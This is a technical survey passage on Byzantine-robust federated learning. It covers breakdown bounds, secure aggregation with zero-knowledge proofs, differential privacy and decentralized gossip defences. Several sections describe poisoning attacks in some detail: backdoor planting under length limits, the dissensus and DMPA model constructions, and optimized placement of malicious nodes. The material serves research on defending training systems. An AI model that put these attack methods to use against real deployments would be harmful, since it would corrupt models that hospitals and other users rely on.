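Allouah and colleagues proved that, under this measure, attackers who control a share $1/(2+B^2)$ of the clients can defeat every possible method, as long as $G$ is positive. This share, called the breakdown point, falls from one half when $B = 0$ to a third when $B = 1$ and a quarter when $B^2 = 2$.

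The threshold comes from a case in which most honest clients have nearly flat losses. Suppose $f$ honest clients have the gradient $u$ and the other $n - 2f$ have a gradient close to zero. The average honest gradient is $\frac{f}{n-f}u$, and the average squared length is $\frac{f}{n-f}\|u\|^2$. The ratio of the average squared length to the squared length of the average is therefore $\frac{n-f}{f}$. If we ignore $G$, this ratio can be at most $1 + B^2$, so the case can occur once $f/n$ reaches $1/(2+B^2)$. The honest optimum then depends almost entirely on those $f$ honest clients. The $f$ malicious clients can invent equally steep losses with a minimum arbitrarily far away, and the server can't tell which group is honest.

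Below the breakdown point, the final model's loss must exceed the best possible honest loss by at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

in the worst case. With 100 clients and $B^2 = 2$, the middle fraction is 0.17 for ten attackers, 1 for 20 and 6 for 24. With $B = 0$, it would be only 0.46 for 24 attackers. The error can therefore rise steeply well before half of the clients are malicious.

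For convex client losses, Allouah and colleagues show that the condition holds with $B^2 = 2L/\mu - 1$, where $L$ is the largest curvature of any client's loss and $\mu$ describes how curved the average loss is. If $L/\mu = 10$, this gives $B^2 = 19$ and a breakdown point below 5%. The same clients may also satisfy the condition with a smaller $B$, in which case the true breakdown point is higher. Attacks also often do less damage than the worst case. In one regression test, seven honest clients each held a single, different example and three clients were malicious, and training still succeeded using nearest-neighbor mixing with a trimmed mean.

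### Learned aggregation weights

Most robust rules give equal weight to the clients that pass their filter, which can leave some classes underrepresented. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, instead choose the weights $a_i$ during training, together with the model:

$$\min_{w,\,a}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i F_i(w), \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1,\quad 0 \le a_i \le a_{\max}$$

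At most $k$ weights may be nonzero, so the server always excludes at least $n - k$ clients. The limit $a_{\max}$ prevents it from relying on only a few. Each training step, in a method they call FedLAW, needs two exchanges with the clients:

1. The clients send their gradients $g_i$, and the server uses the current weights to compute a trial model.
2. The clients send their losses $\ell_i$ and gradients $\tilde{g}_i$ at the trial model.
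3. The server changes each weight to $a_i + \alpha\beta\,\langle g_i, \sum_j a_j\tilde{g}_j\rangle - \beta\ell_i$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. It keeps the $k$ largest values, adjusts them to satisfy the limits and updates the model.

A client gains weight if its gradient agrees with the group's gradient at the trial model, and loses weight if it reports a high loss. Parsa and colleagues argue that this balances the honest clients' contributions. But an honest client with unusual data may have a high loss, so the method could reduce the influence of the clients it is supposed to help. A malicious client can also report a false loss, a case Parsa and colleagues cover in a separate proof.

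The experiments used 200 clients, up to 40% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 with moderately different data and flipped labels, the method reached 70.5% with 40% malicious clients, compared with 62.2% for the next best, Bulyan, which isn't designed for so many attackers. With very different data and reversed gradients, it led by 59.4% to 56.2%, and under *A Little Is Enough* it only matched the strongest alternatives. The five attacks in the main experiments did not include mimic, the attack that most directly targets differences between honest clients.

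### Who loses accuracy when a few hospitals cooperate

Most of these experiments divide a standard dataset artificially among dozens of clients. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight aggregation rules on medical data from real institutions: heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer in six regions and skin lesions at six centers.

Even against one attacker, four hospitals are too few for Krum and Multi-Krum, and six are too few for Bulyan. With four hospitals, the trimmed mean equals the median, and bucketing in pairs would leave only two groups.

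In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) used Krum with four clients, simulated aircraft operators whose engines failed in different ways. The attacker planted a backdoor that hid approaching failures. It succeeded 94.9% of the time under plain averaging and about a tenth as often under Krum. When two of the four operators colluded, the median and trimmed mean failed completely, but Krum still worked. That result is fragile, because with four clients each Krum score depends on a single neighbor, so Krum would normally select one of two identical malicious updates.

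For the hospitals, Malkani first measured what the rules cost when everyone was honest. The table gives results with equal weights for all institutions. The breast cancer figures show how often the model ranks two patients' survival in the right order, and the skin lesion figures give all types of lesion equal importance:

| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9% | 82.0% | 49.6% |
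| Centered clipping | 73.4% | 81.9% | 49.4% |
| Multi-Krum | too few clients | 81.2% | 48.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8% | 80.5% | 46.5% |
| Median | 72.8% | 79.2% | 44.3% |
| Geometric median | 70.1% | 79.7% | 44.2% |
| Krum | too few clients | 69.0% | 23.2% |

The median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centered clipping gave the least influence to institutions whose updates were far from the rest, whether those institutions were small or large. For heart disease, this was the Swiss hospital, which had only 30 training patients. For skin lesions, it was the largest center, which held 53.4% of the training images but, under the median, had less than half the influence it would have had if all centers counted equally. The smallest center gained influence, and its own accuracy rose from 76.6% under plain averaging to 91.3% under the geometric median.

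Weighting hospitals by their number of patients creates a different problem, because some hospitals can lose all influence on the model. A weighted median returns the update of any client that holds more than half of the total weight. For skin lesions, the largest center therefore determined the model alone, even without an attack. The other five centers gained at most 0.7 points on their own patients by staying in the group. For heart disease, the weighted median gave the Swiss hospital no influence, and the lowest accuracy at any hospital was 58.8%, compared with 69.8% under the unweighted median.

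When the largest skin center was the attacker, accuracy under the unweighted robust rules fell by 10.9 to 13.3 points. To find out how much of this the malicious updates caused, Malkani also trained models without that center. For the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centered clipping, losing the center's honest data accounted for 7.5 to 10.4 points and the attack for only 2.3 to 3.8. With weighted versions of the median, geometric median and centered clipping, the attack alone lowered accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 points.

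Average accuracy across hospitals can also hide damage to a single hospital. A version of the *A Little Is Enough* attack hardly changed accuracy at the worst-served heart hospital when the server combined client updates by plain averaging, but lowered it by 9.5 points when the server used the median.

The study used simple models, and the breast cancer test data contained only 32 deaths, so its regional results are uncertain. Malkani recommends either centered clipping with equal weights or a rule that first selects updates without regard to size and then weights them by the number of patients.

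## Checking updates the server is not allowed to see

Krum, the median and FLTrust all need a server that can read each client's update, but this also lets the server learn about the data used to compute it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with a separate parameter for each word. The gradient for that parameter is non-zero only if the user typed the word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words the user recently typed.

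The server needs only the sum of the updates to train the model by plain averaging. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to give the server this sum while hiding the individual updates. In the keyboard example, the server would learn that at least one person in the round typed a word, but not who.

### Masks that cancel

In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, for each parameter. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. All arithmetic is modulo a fixed number $R$, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $R-1$.

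Suppose $R = 100$ and three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 9:

| Client | Value | Mask with A | Mask with B | Mask with C | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | | +40 | +25 | 70 |
| B | 7 | −40 | | +70 | 37 |
| C | 9 | −25 | −70 | | 14 |

The three messages add up to 121, which is 21 modulo 100, the sum of the original values.

If C loses its connection before sending anything, its masks remain in the sum of the other two messages, 107. The clients prepare for this by splitting their secrets into shares and giving one share to each of the others. Any group above a set size, which is at least half the clients, can reconstruct a secret from its shares, while a smaller group learns nothing. The server uses these shares to recover C's masks and computes 107 − 25 − 70 = 12, the sum for A and B.

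If C was only slow and its message of 14 arrives after this recovery, the server can remove the two masks and read C's value, 9. To prevent this, each client adds a further, private mask and shares that out too. The server may request either a client's pairwise masks or its private mask, and honest clients never release both.

Clients derive the masks from short shared seeds to save bandwidth. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit parameters, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Aggregation still works if up to a third of clients drop out. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes a version that also stays private against an attacker who sees everything on the server and controls up to a third of the devices. The server's work is a larger obstacle because, according to *LightSecAgg* (2021),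 it grows with the square of the number of clients and takes up most of the running time.

### How the masks protect an attacker

A masked value looks random whatever the client put into it. If C submitted 48 instead of 9, it would send 53 instead of 14, and the server would have no reason to find 53 more suspicious than 14. The sum would rise from 21 to 60. As *SAFELearning* (2021) points out, an attacker can therefore submit any parameters it likes.

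The server can no longer calculate the distances for Krum, sort values for the median, compare directions for FLTrust or measure an update's length. It can ask clients to shorten their own updates, but a client running altered software may not comply. The geometric median method RFA needs only sums, but it relies on clients to follow the protocol. The server can still use defenses that work on the finished aggregate or the global model, such as adding noise or taking a vote across several models.

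A malicious client can also sabotage the protocol by using a different mask from the one it agreed on. The masks then do not cancel, and the server gets a meaningless sum.

### RoFL

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) has each client attach a zero-knowledge proof to its hidden update. The proof shows the server that the update's length, or the size of each parameter, is below a limit, without revealing anything else about the update.

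1. For each parameter $w$ with mask $r$, the client sends the pair $(g^w h^r,\ g^r)$, where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group. This is a commitment, which hides $w$ but prevents the client from changing it later.
2. The client proves that every parameter lies in the permitted range.
3. If the limit applies to the update's length, the client also commits to the square of each parameter and proves that the squares add up to less than the limit squared.
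4. The server multiplies all the clients' values of $g^r$ and checks the product against the total mask it recovered. A mismatch means that someone used the wrong masks.
5. Multiplying the clients' commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their updates. The server removes the total mask and works out the sum, which is feasible because each entry is a fairly small number.

Step 2 is necessary even for a limit on length, because the arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 97, for instance, the square of 20 is 12, which is less than the square of 4, so a parameter of 20 would pass a length limit of 4.

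The server can set the limit from the lengths clients report. Lycklama and colleagues use 1.5 times the median. Dishonest clients cannot push the median beyond the range of honest reports if they are a minority.

The proofs require a lot of computation and bandwidth. For a model with 262,000 parameters and a limit on the length of each update, a fast client machine took 157 seconds to create the proofs and a slower one took 514 seconds. The server took about 20 seconds per client to check them. Each client uploaded 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without protection.

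Lycklama and colleagues reduced the time in two ways. For limits on single parameters, the server checks a random subset, chosen after the clients have committed to their values. If at least 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, about 3,700 checks will miss the violation only once in 100 million cases. But if only one of 262,000 parameters is too large, the same number of checks finds it about 1.4% of the time. This shortcut doesn't work for limits on length, because one huge unchecked parameter could make the sum of squares wrap around. For those limits, clients can train a compressed model with fewer parameters.

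The table shows the results for a CIFAR-10 model with 273,000 parameters and 48 clients. The times for the two full checks are extrapolations.

| Method | Accuracy | Time per round | Data sent, relative to secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 86% | 21 s | 1× |
| Limit on length, full check | 85% | 2,250 s | 36× |
| Limit on length, compressed model | 82% | 208 s | 5× |
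| Limit on each parameter, full check | 85% | 2,216 s | 24× |
| Limit on each parameter, random check | 85% | 131 s | 24× |

Computing time and upload size grow in proportion to the model's size. For a keyboard model with three million parameters, a full check of the length would take a fast client about half an hour and make it upload about 860 megabytes per round. Checking 6,500 such clients would take one server about 17 days, although the work can be divided among many machines.

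### Attacks that remain possible within a length limit

Lycklama and colleagues also tested how much protection a length limit gives, using handwritten digits with 30 clients per round and CIFAR-10 with 40. One malicious client that attacked in a single round could not plant a backdoor under the limit, whether it targeted common or rare inputs. This held for three attacks designed around the limit, including Neurotoxin.

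An attacker that took part in every round reached a 50% success rate on rare inputs after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10, while its success rate on common inputs stayed below 10%. Adding an artificial trigger to common inputs made them behave like rare ones, raising the success rate by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and 25 on CIFAR-10. The model also memorized the attacker's labels for pictures of random noise in fewer than 100 rounds.

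Under the limit, attackers who wrote their own updates often had only a modest advantage over those who just poisoned their data. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that the remaining attacks exploit the model's ability to learn rare examples, which is also needed to serve honest users with unusual data. They consider the limit worthwhile because a phone is much more likely to take part in one round than in hundreds.

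RoFL can detect an invalid contribution but cannot remove it from the sum, so the server has to abandon the round. Attackers could therefore stop training by sending invalid proofs. If one phone in a thousand is malicious, more than 99.8% of rounds with 6,500 phones would include at least one malicious phone.

### EIFFeL and ACORN

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by having clients check one another. Each client splits its update and a proof into shares and sends an encrypted share to every other client. These clients test their shares and report to the server, which uses an error-correcting code to recover the right result even if some reports are false. The clients then add up only their shares of the valid updates. This works if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious.

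EIFFeL can apply any test that uses a single update and public information. For example, the server can require an update to point in roughly the same direction as one computed from clean data. EIFFeL cannot run Krum or the median, which compare different clients' updates. An earlier system, BREA, ran Multi-Krum on hidden updates, but it revealed the distance between every pair of updates and took 18.5 times as long as EIFFeL with 250 clients.

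EIFFeL takes longer and transfers more data as the numbers of clients and parameters grow. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, a round took 2.4 seconds for updates of 1,000 numbers. For 10,000 numbers it took 20.5 seconds, and each client transferred 132 megabytes. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore compressed a CIFAR-10 model's updates from 273,000 numbers to 10,000, which lowered accuracy by about 7%.

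*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) makes the messages much smaller than RoFL does. RoFL needs a commitment for every parameter, while ACORN uses one 256-bit commitment for the whole update and packs several parameters into each encrypted number. When it finds an invalid update, the ACORN-detect version aborts the round, and the ACORN-robust version removes the client responsible.

Bell and colleagues compared the systems for 1,000 clients and 262,144 parameters, partly by extrapolation:

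| System | Invalid updates | Data per client |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | accepted | 0.7 MB |
| RoFL | stop the round | more than 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | removed | 240 GB |
| ACORN-detect | stop the round | 1.0 MB |
| ACORN-robust, up to 5% malicious | removed | 1.4 MB |
| ACORN-robust, up to 33% malicious | removed | 14 MB |

The computing cost did not fall as much. In ACORN-detect, a laptop still needed up to 80 seconds to process 250,000 parameters.

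To find who used a wrong mask, ACORN-robust has both clients in a pair commit to the mask they share. If the commitments differ, at least one client is cheating. Two malicious clients could cover for each other, so clients commit before they know their partners. The server then removes cheaters in several steps. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) puts the total at 9 to 13 message exchanges for 1,000 clients, and the server has to wait for slow phones in each one.

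Ma and colleagues' own system, Armadillo, needs three exchanges. Clients encrypt their updates, and a small group of clients helps the server decrypt only the sum. An Armadillo client does about 1.6 times as much computation as an ACORN-robust client, but the whole process is up to 8.9 times faster. Like ACORN-robust, Armadillo protects privacy only if the server follows the protocol. Ma and colleagues also object that some earlier systems claimed privacy against a malicious server without proving that this privacy still holds when input checks are added.

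RoFL, ACORN and Armadillo all enforce limits on the size of updates. An attack such as *A Little Is Enough* easily stays within these limits because it keeps each update close to the honest ones.

### Comparing the sums of small groups

A server can also run secure aggregation separately in several small groups and compare the results, which requires no proofs. *Meta Federated Learning* (Aramoon, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies Krum, the median or another robust rule to the group sums. This resembles bucketing, except that the server never sees the updates inside a group.

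Larger groups give clients more privacy but make the defense less robust. If 1% of clients are malicious, about 95% of groups of five contain no attackers, but only 37% of groups of 100 do. With groups of 100, most of the sums would be contaminated and a robust rule could fail. Bell and colleagues put the smallest acceptable group for privacy and accuracy at 100 to 10,000 clients, depending on the application.

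In tests on traffic signs and house numbers, all six defenses that Aramoon and colleagues tried stopped backdoors better when they worked on group sums, and Krum improved the most. However, the comparison held the number of contaminated inputs fixed. For three of 15 inputs to be contaminated, three of 15 clients must be malicious in ordinary training, but only three of 75 need to be when clients are in groups of five. The grouped defenses therefore faced a weaker attacker and used more clients.

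### Robust rules under encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In principle, it could run any robust rule this way, but sorting and comparing encrypted numbers is very slow. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Lancelot*, leave the sorting to a second party, a trusted key center:

1. Clients encrypt their models and send them to the server.
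2. The server calculates the encrypted distances between models and sends them to the key center.
3. The key center decrypts and sorts the distances, then returns an encrypted list of the clients to keep.
4. The server combines the chosen models without learning which ones they are, and the key center decrypts the result.

For Krum with ten clients and a model of 21 million parameters, this took 548 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data), compared with 30 seconds without encryption and 11,560 with a standard encryption library. With 100 clients and a slightly larger model, a median-type rule took almost 14 hours instead of 102 seconds. The key center also has to be trustworthy, because it sees all the distances and could decrypt every client's model by cooperating with the server.

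*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single key center with two or more servers that must cooperate to decrypt anything. The updates stay private as long as at least one server is honest. To avoid sorting under encryption, each client multiplies its encrypted update by the same secret random number, which is itself encrypted. The servers calculate distances or other statistics from these masked updates and together decrypt only the masked results. Distances of 2, 3 and 7 might become 26, 39 and 91, which are in the same order. The ratios also stay the same, so the servers learn the relative sizes of the values.

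This system can run Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, and it lets clients verify that the servers applied the rule correctly. Kasyap and colleagues report that the system is up to ten times faster than ELSA, a two-server protocol by Rathee (2023). The main obstacle may be finding independent operators for the servers. According to Lycklama and colleagues, companies have struggled to deploy systems with several servers, even when they tried to involve an outside non-profit organization.

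### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment avoids most of this cryptography. The hardware can prove which program it is running, so clients can encrypt their updates so that only an approved program can read them. That program could run Krum or the trimmed mean on the individual updates at nearly normal speed, while the operator sees only the result.

Of the methods in this section that allow such detailed checks, only this one has a documented large-scale deployment. Daly, Xiao and colleagues described that deployment, a Gboard system in which the servers also compute the updates.

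Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program's reviewers. They also have to trust that nobody can extract secrets by physically tampering with the hardware or observing side effects such as timing. Researchers have repeatedly done this with earlier designs.

### Differential privacy

Even a sum can reveal something about one person's data. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, so that one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of about $e^\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy but requires more noise.

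If clients don't trust the server, each can add noise to its own update before sending it. This noise also makes attackers harder to detect. Suppose honest values for a parameter normally vary by 0.02, and clients add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. An attacker can then shift its value by 0.2 instead of 0.02 and still look ordinary. If the attacker repeats the same shift every round, it remains after the honest clients' noise cancels out.

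*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) showed that combining such noise with robust rules works worse as models grow. A common method limits each example's gradient to length $C$, averages over a batch of $b$ examples and adds noise with a standard deviation of about $C/b$ to each of the $d$ parameters. The noise has a total length of about $C\sqrt{d}/b$, while the true gradient's length is at most $C$. With ten malicious clients out of 100, Krum's guarantee requires the true gradient to be at least about 21 times as long as the error, which includes this noise, so $b$ must exceed about $21\sqrt{d}$. For a million parameters, every client would need about 21,000 examples in each batch.

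Allouah and colleagues studied the best possible compromise in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023). They proved that any method that is both private and robust must lose some accuracy. To see the size of the loss, suppose each client has $m$ examples and adds noise with a standard deviation of about $1/(\varepsilon m)$ to each parameter. With a very good robust rule, the squared error is of order

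$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2} + \frac{f}{n}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m^2} + G^2\right)$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of privacy without attackers. The rest is the cost of having $f$ malicious clients, who can hide in both the noise and the differences between honest clients' data, measured by $G$.

If the server aggregates updates with the median or trimmed mean, the $1/(\varepsilon^2 m^2)$ inside the parentheses can grow by a factor of $d$, which makes it $f$ times as large as the first term. Allouah and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this by searching for the group of $n - f$ clients whose updates vary least, measuring each group along the direction in which its updates vary most. But with ten attackers among 100 clients, there are about 17 trillion groups to search.

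The conflict is much milder when the server limits each update's length and adds noise only to the sum. The noise then does not hide individual updates from the server's checks, and the length limit that privacy requires also restricts attackers. Lycklama and colleagues note that RoFL suits this approach because its proofs can enforce the limit on hidden updates.

Client-level differential privacy guarantees some robustness. If one client can change the probability of a result by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, then $f$ clients can change it by at most $e^{f\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon = 1$, this is 2.7 for one attacker but about 22,000 for ten, so the guarantee soon becomes useless. In tests by Aramoon and colleagues, clipping with noise failed to stop scaled-up backdoors with an artificial trigger. The tests used very little noise (a standard deviation of 0.001), but more noise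 would have further reduced the model's accuracy.

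## Training without a central server or common rounds

All the defenses so far depend on a central server, which the clients have to trust and which can fail or become a bottleneck. In decentralized federated learning, each client trains its own model, sends it directly to a few other clients, called its neighbors, and averages the models it receives with its own. Hospitals can train this way without putting one organization in charge. Sensors may have no alternative, because their signals reach only nearby devices.

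Let $w_i$ be client $i$'s model and $a_{ij}$ the weight it gives to client $j$'s model. Each client's weights, including the one for its own model, add up to 1. In plain averaging, which researchers call gossip, every client computes

$$w_i \leftarrow \sum_j a_{ij} w_j$$

In a connected network without attackers, repeating this step brings all clients to the same model, even those with no direct link.

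Without a server, a malicious client can send a different model to each neighbor, like a traitor in the Byzantine generals problem. One malicious client linked to everyone can affect the whole network, while many in a remote corner may do little harm. The important quantity is therefore $\delta_i$, the total weight that honest client $i$ gives to malicious neighbors. A common formula sets the weight that client $i$ gives to neighbor $j$ to $a_{ij} = 1/(1+\max(d_i,d_j))$, where $d_i$ is client $i$'s number of neighbors. A malicious client can understate its number of neighbors, but this never raises its weight above $1/(1+d_i)$.

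### ClippedGossip

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, by He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, adapts centered clipping to this setting. Each client uses its own model as the reference point and limits how far any neighbor can pull it away:

$$w_i \leftarrow \sum_j a_{ij}\left(w_i + (w_j - w_i)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau_i}{\|w_j - w_i\|}\right)\right)$$

Suppose a client holds the value 1.0 and gives equal weight to itself and three neighbors. Two honest neighbors send 0.9 and 1.2, and a malicious one sends −10. Plain averaging gives about −1.73. Clipping with $\tau_i = 0.5$ limits the malicious neighbor's difference from the client's value to 0.5 before averaging, so the result is 0.9.

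The guarantee requires that the honest clients would still form a connected network if all malicious clients disappeared. It also depends on how well connected that network is, which the spectral gap $\gamma$ measures. The gap is 0 for a disconnected network and 1 for one in which everyone has a link to everyone else. If $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest malicious weight around any honest client, one round multiplies the honest clients' mean squared distance from their average by at most

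$$\left(1 - \gamma + c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}\right)^2$$

for some constant $c$. The theorem therefore guarantees that the clients move closer together only if $\gamma > c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}$. In training, the squared gradient ends up at most of order $\delta_{\max}G^2/\gamma^2$, where $G$ again measures the differences between honest clients' data. One of the test networks, a grid whose edges wrap around, had a gap of 0.131, while two groups joined by a single link had a gap of 0.043. For the same malicious weight, the bound is about nine times as large for the second network.

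The formula for $\tau_i$ is hard to use in practice because, as Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, it requires each client to know which of its neighbors are honest. He et al. instead set $\tau_i$ with a rule of thumb based on the distances to the closest neighbors, and found that small changes in $\tau_i$ made little difference.

### Splitting the network

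A few links can be enough to defeat any method. Suppose all clients in group A hold the value 0. One link leads from A to group B and another to a malicious client, which also has a link to B. He and colleagues compare two situations:

- Group B also holds 0, and the malicious client pretends to belong to a third group that holds 1. The correct average is 0.
- Group B holds 1, and the malicious client pretends to belong to a third group that holds 0. The correct average is 0.5.

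In both situations, group A sees one group with 0 and one with 1, and cannot tell which is real. So its answer must be off by at least 0.25 in one of the situations. If each group has ten members, the malicious client needs only 2 of the network's 93 links.

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024), also by Gaucher and colleagues, turns this problem into a general limit. If every link has weight 1, the limit on malicious neighbors is half the network's algebraic connectivity, another measure of how well the honest clients are connected. Above this limit, no method can guarantee that a round of communication brings the honest clients closer to their original average. If all clients are linked to each other, the connectivity equals the number of honest clients, so the limit is a third of all clients, lower than the half that a server can tolerate. For ten honest clients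 in a ring, the connectivity is only about 0.38, so a single malicious neighbor exceeds the limit.

He and colleagues also built an attack for such networks, called dissensus. Malicious neighbors of client $i$ send a model that counteracts the pull of its honest neighbors:

$$w_j = w_i - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta_i}\sum_{k\ \text{honest}} a_{ik}(w_k - w_i)$$

Suppose a client holds 1.0, its two honest neighbors hold 1.2 and 1.4, and all weights are ¼. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a malicious neighbor sends 0.4. The average is then 1.0, as if the client had not communicated. A larger $\varepsilon$ pushes the client away from its honest neighbors. The attacker needs to know the honest models, but the model it sends can look ordinary because it stays close to the client's own. In a fully connected network, the changes cancel out across clients, so the attack has no counterpart in training with a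 server.

When attackers near the link between two groups used the dissensus attack, ClippedGossip's accuracy fell as the attackers' weight increased. At high weights, the average of all honest models was less accurate than the average within a group, because the two groups had converged to different models.

Other robust rules can split a network even without an attacker. In one test, ten clients in one group held the digits 0 to 4 and ten in another held 5 to 9, with one link between the groups. The geometric median and trimmed mean treated the single model arriving over that link as an outlier and discarded it, reaching only about 50% accuracy. ClippedGossip did as well as plain averaging. Adding a second link nearly doubled the spectral gap, but the geometric median and trimmed mean improved only when the clients also used bucketing.

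### BALANCE

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, have clients reject dissimilar models instead of clipping them. In their method, BALANCE, client $i$ accepts a neighbor's model in round $t$ of $T$ only if

$$\|w_i - w_j\| \le c\,e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\|w_i\|$$

The client averages the accepted models, then averages the result equally with its own model. With the default settings, $c = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, the permitted distance falls from 30% of the length of the client's own model to 11% by the end of training. The limit tightens because honest models should become more alike. The client does not need to know how many of its neighbors are malicious.

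The main tests used 20 clients with ten neighbors each, and four of the clients were malicious. The table gives the highest error rate among honest clients on MNIST. The third column shows results for the attack that Fang, Cao and colleagues had earlier designed against the trimmed mean.

| Rule | No attack | Trimmed-mean attack | *A Little Is Enough* | Dissensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% | 91% | 13% | 91% |
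| Trimmed mean | 11% | 81% | 16% | 86% |
| Median | 14% | 63% | 18% | 87% |
| Krum | 10% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Self-centered clipping | 10% | 91% | 10% | 91% |
| BALANCE | 10% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Several of these rules left clients worse off than training alone, which gave an error rate of 29%. Krum did well in the main test, but its error rate rose to 46% even without an attack when each client had examples of only three digits. BALANCE's error rate stayed at 10% in that case and reached at most 14% under attack. In the main test, an adaptive attack designed against BALANCE raised its error rate to only 11%.

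The results for self-centered clipping may not apply to ClippedGossip, although Fang, Zhang and colleagues present the two as the same method. The version they describe limits the length of each received model, so a malicious client could send an honest client a copy of that client's own model with every sign reversed, and clipping would not change it. ClippedGossip limits the distance between the received model and the client's own, so it would reduce the effect of the reversed model.

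The convergence proof for BALANCE also adds little. With the MNIST settings, the bound on the squared length of the gradient contains the term $2000\rho\psi$, where $\rho$ and $\psi$ are upper limits on the lengths of the gradient and the model. The proof already assumes that this squared length is at most $\rho^2$, so the bound is informative only if $\rho$ is more than 2,000 times $\psi$.

### Choosing which clients to compromise

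Most tests place the malicious clients at random or in fixed positions. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, let the attacker choose. If $A$ is the matrix of weights $a_{ij}$, the entry $(A^t)_{ij}$ shows how much of client $j$'s model reaches client $i$ after $t$ rounds of averaging. The attacker looks for the set of malicious clients that maximizes

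$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{malicious}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}(A^t)_{ij}$$

It repeatedly adds the client that raises the score most, then swaps clients as long as a swap improves the score. This requires a map of the network but no training runs. Choosing the clients with the most links is simpler, but it can pick several that influence the same region.

With plain averaging and five malicious clients out of 50, a backdoor in a network with a dense core and a sparse periphery succeeded 17.0% of the time when the malicious clients were placed at random and 60.6% when their placement was optimized. Under BALANCE, with four malicious clients out of 20, the comparison was with the positions that Fang, Zhang and colleagues had used. Optimized placement raised the backdoor's success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% in a random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% in a ring.

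These tests ran BALANCE with much looser settings than the original ones. The permitted distance started at 1.5 times the length of the client's own model, so a client would at first have accepted even an all-zero model. Neighbors' models also received three quarters of the weight instead of half. Both placements were tested with the same settings, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the success rates may be lower under the original settings.

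*DMPA* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a new way to construct the models that malicious clients send. The clients pool their own honestly trained models and compute the leading eigenvector of their correlation matrix, which captures the main pattern in how the models differ. They then reverse the models and add a correction along that eigenvector. The attack requires no knowledge of honest clients' models, and Feng and colleagues report that it did more damage than earlier attacks when tested on fully connected, star-shaped and ring networks.

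### When updates arrive one at a time

Asynchronous training has a central server but no common rounds. The server applies each update as soon as it arrives, so fast clients don't have to wait for slow ones. But Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all need several updates computed from the same model to compare, and the server has only one at a time.

A late honest update can also be identical to an attack. Suppose the loss is $\frac{1}{2}w^2$, so the gradient equals $w$. A slow client receives the model when $w = 1.0$ and computes a gradient of 1.0. By the time it reports, other clients have moved $w$ to −0.1, slightly past the minimum, where the gradient is −0.1. An attacker who reversed the current gradient and multiplied it by ten would also send 1.0. The server has a record of which version of the model it gave each client and can give old updates less weight, but an attacker can hold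 back an honest gradient until applying it would do harm.

Kardam, which Damaskinos and colleagues proposed in 2018, checks whether a client's gradients change at a plausible rate. For each client, the server computes

$$k_i = \frac{\|g_i^{\text{new}} - g_i^{\text{old}}\|}{\|w^{\text{new}} - w^{\text{old}}\|}$$

and rejects the gradient if this coefficient is among the highest of all clients. In the example, an honest gradient changes by 0.1 when the model moves by 0.1, so its coefficient is 1. A client whose gradient jumps from 1 to −5 over the same distance has a coefficient of 60.

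Like FLDetector, this Lipschitz filter misses a client that adds the same harmful vector every time. It also misses one that reverses every gradient. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) uses a similar filter to protect clients from malicious servers, but finds that a well-crafted model can pass it and still be arbitrarily far from the correct ones. The paper therefore adds a second filter that limits how far the model can move between iterations.

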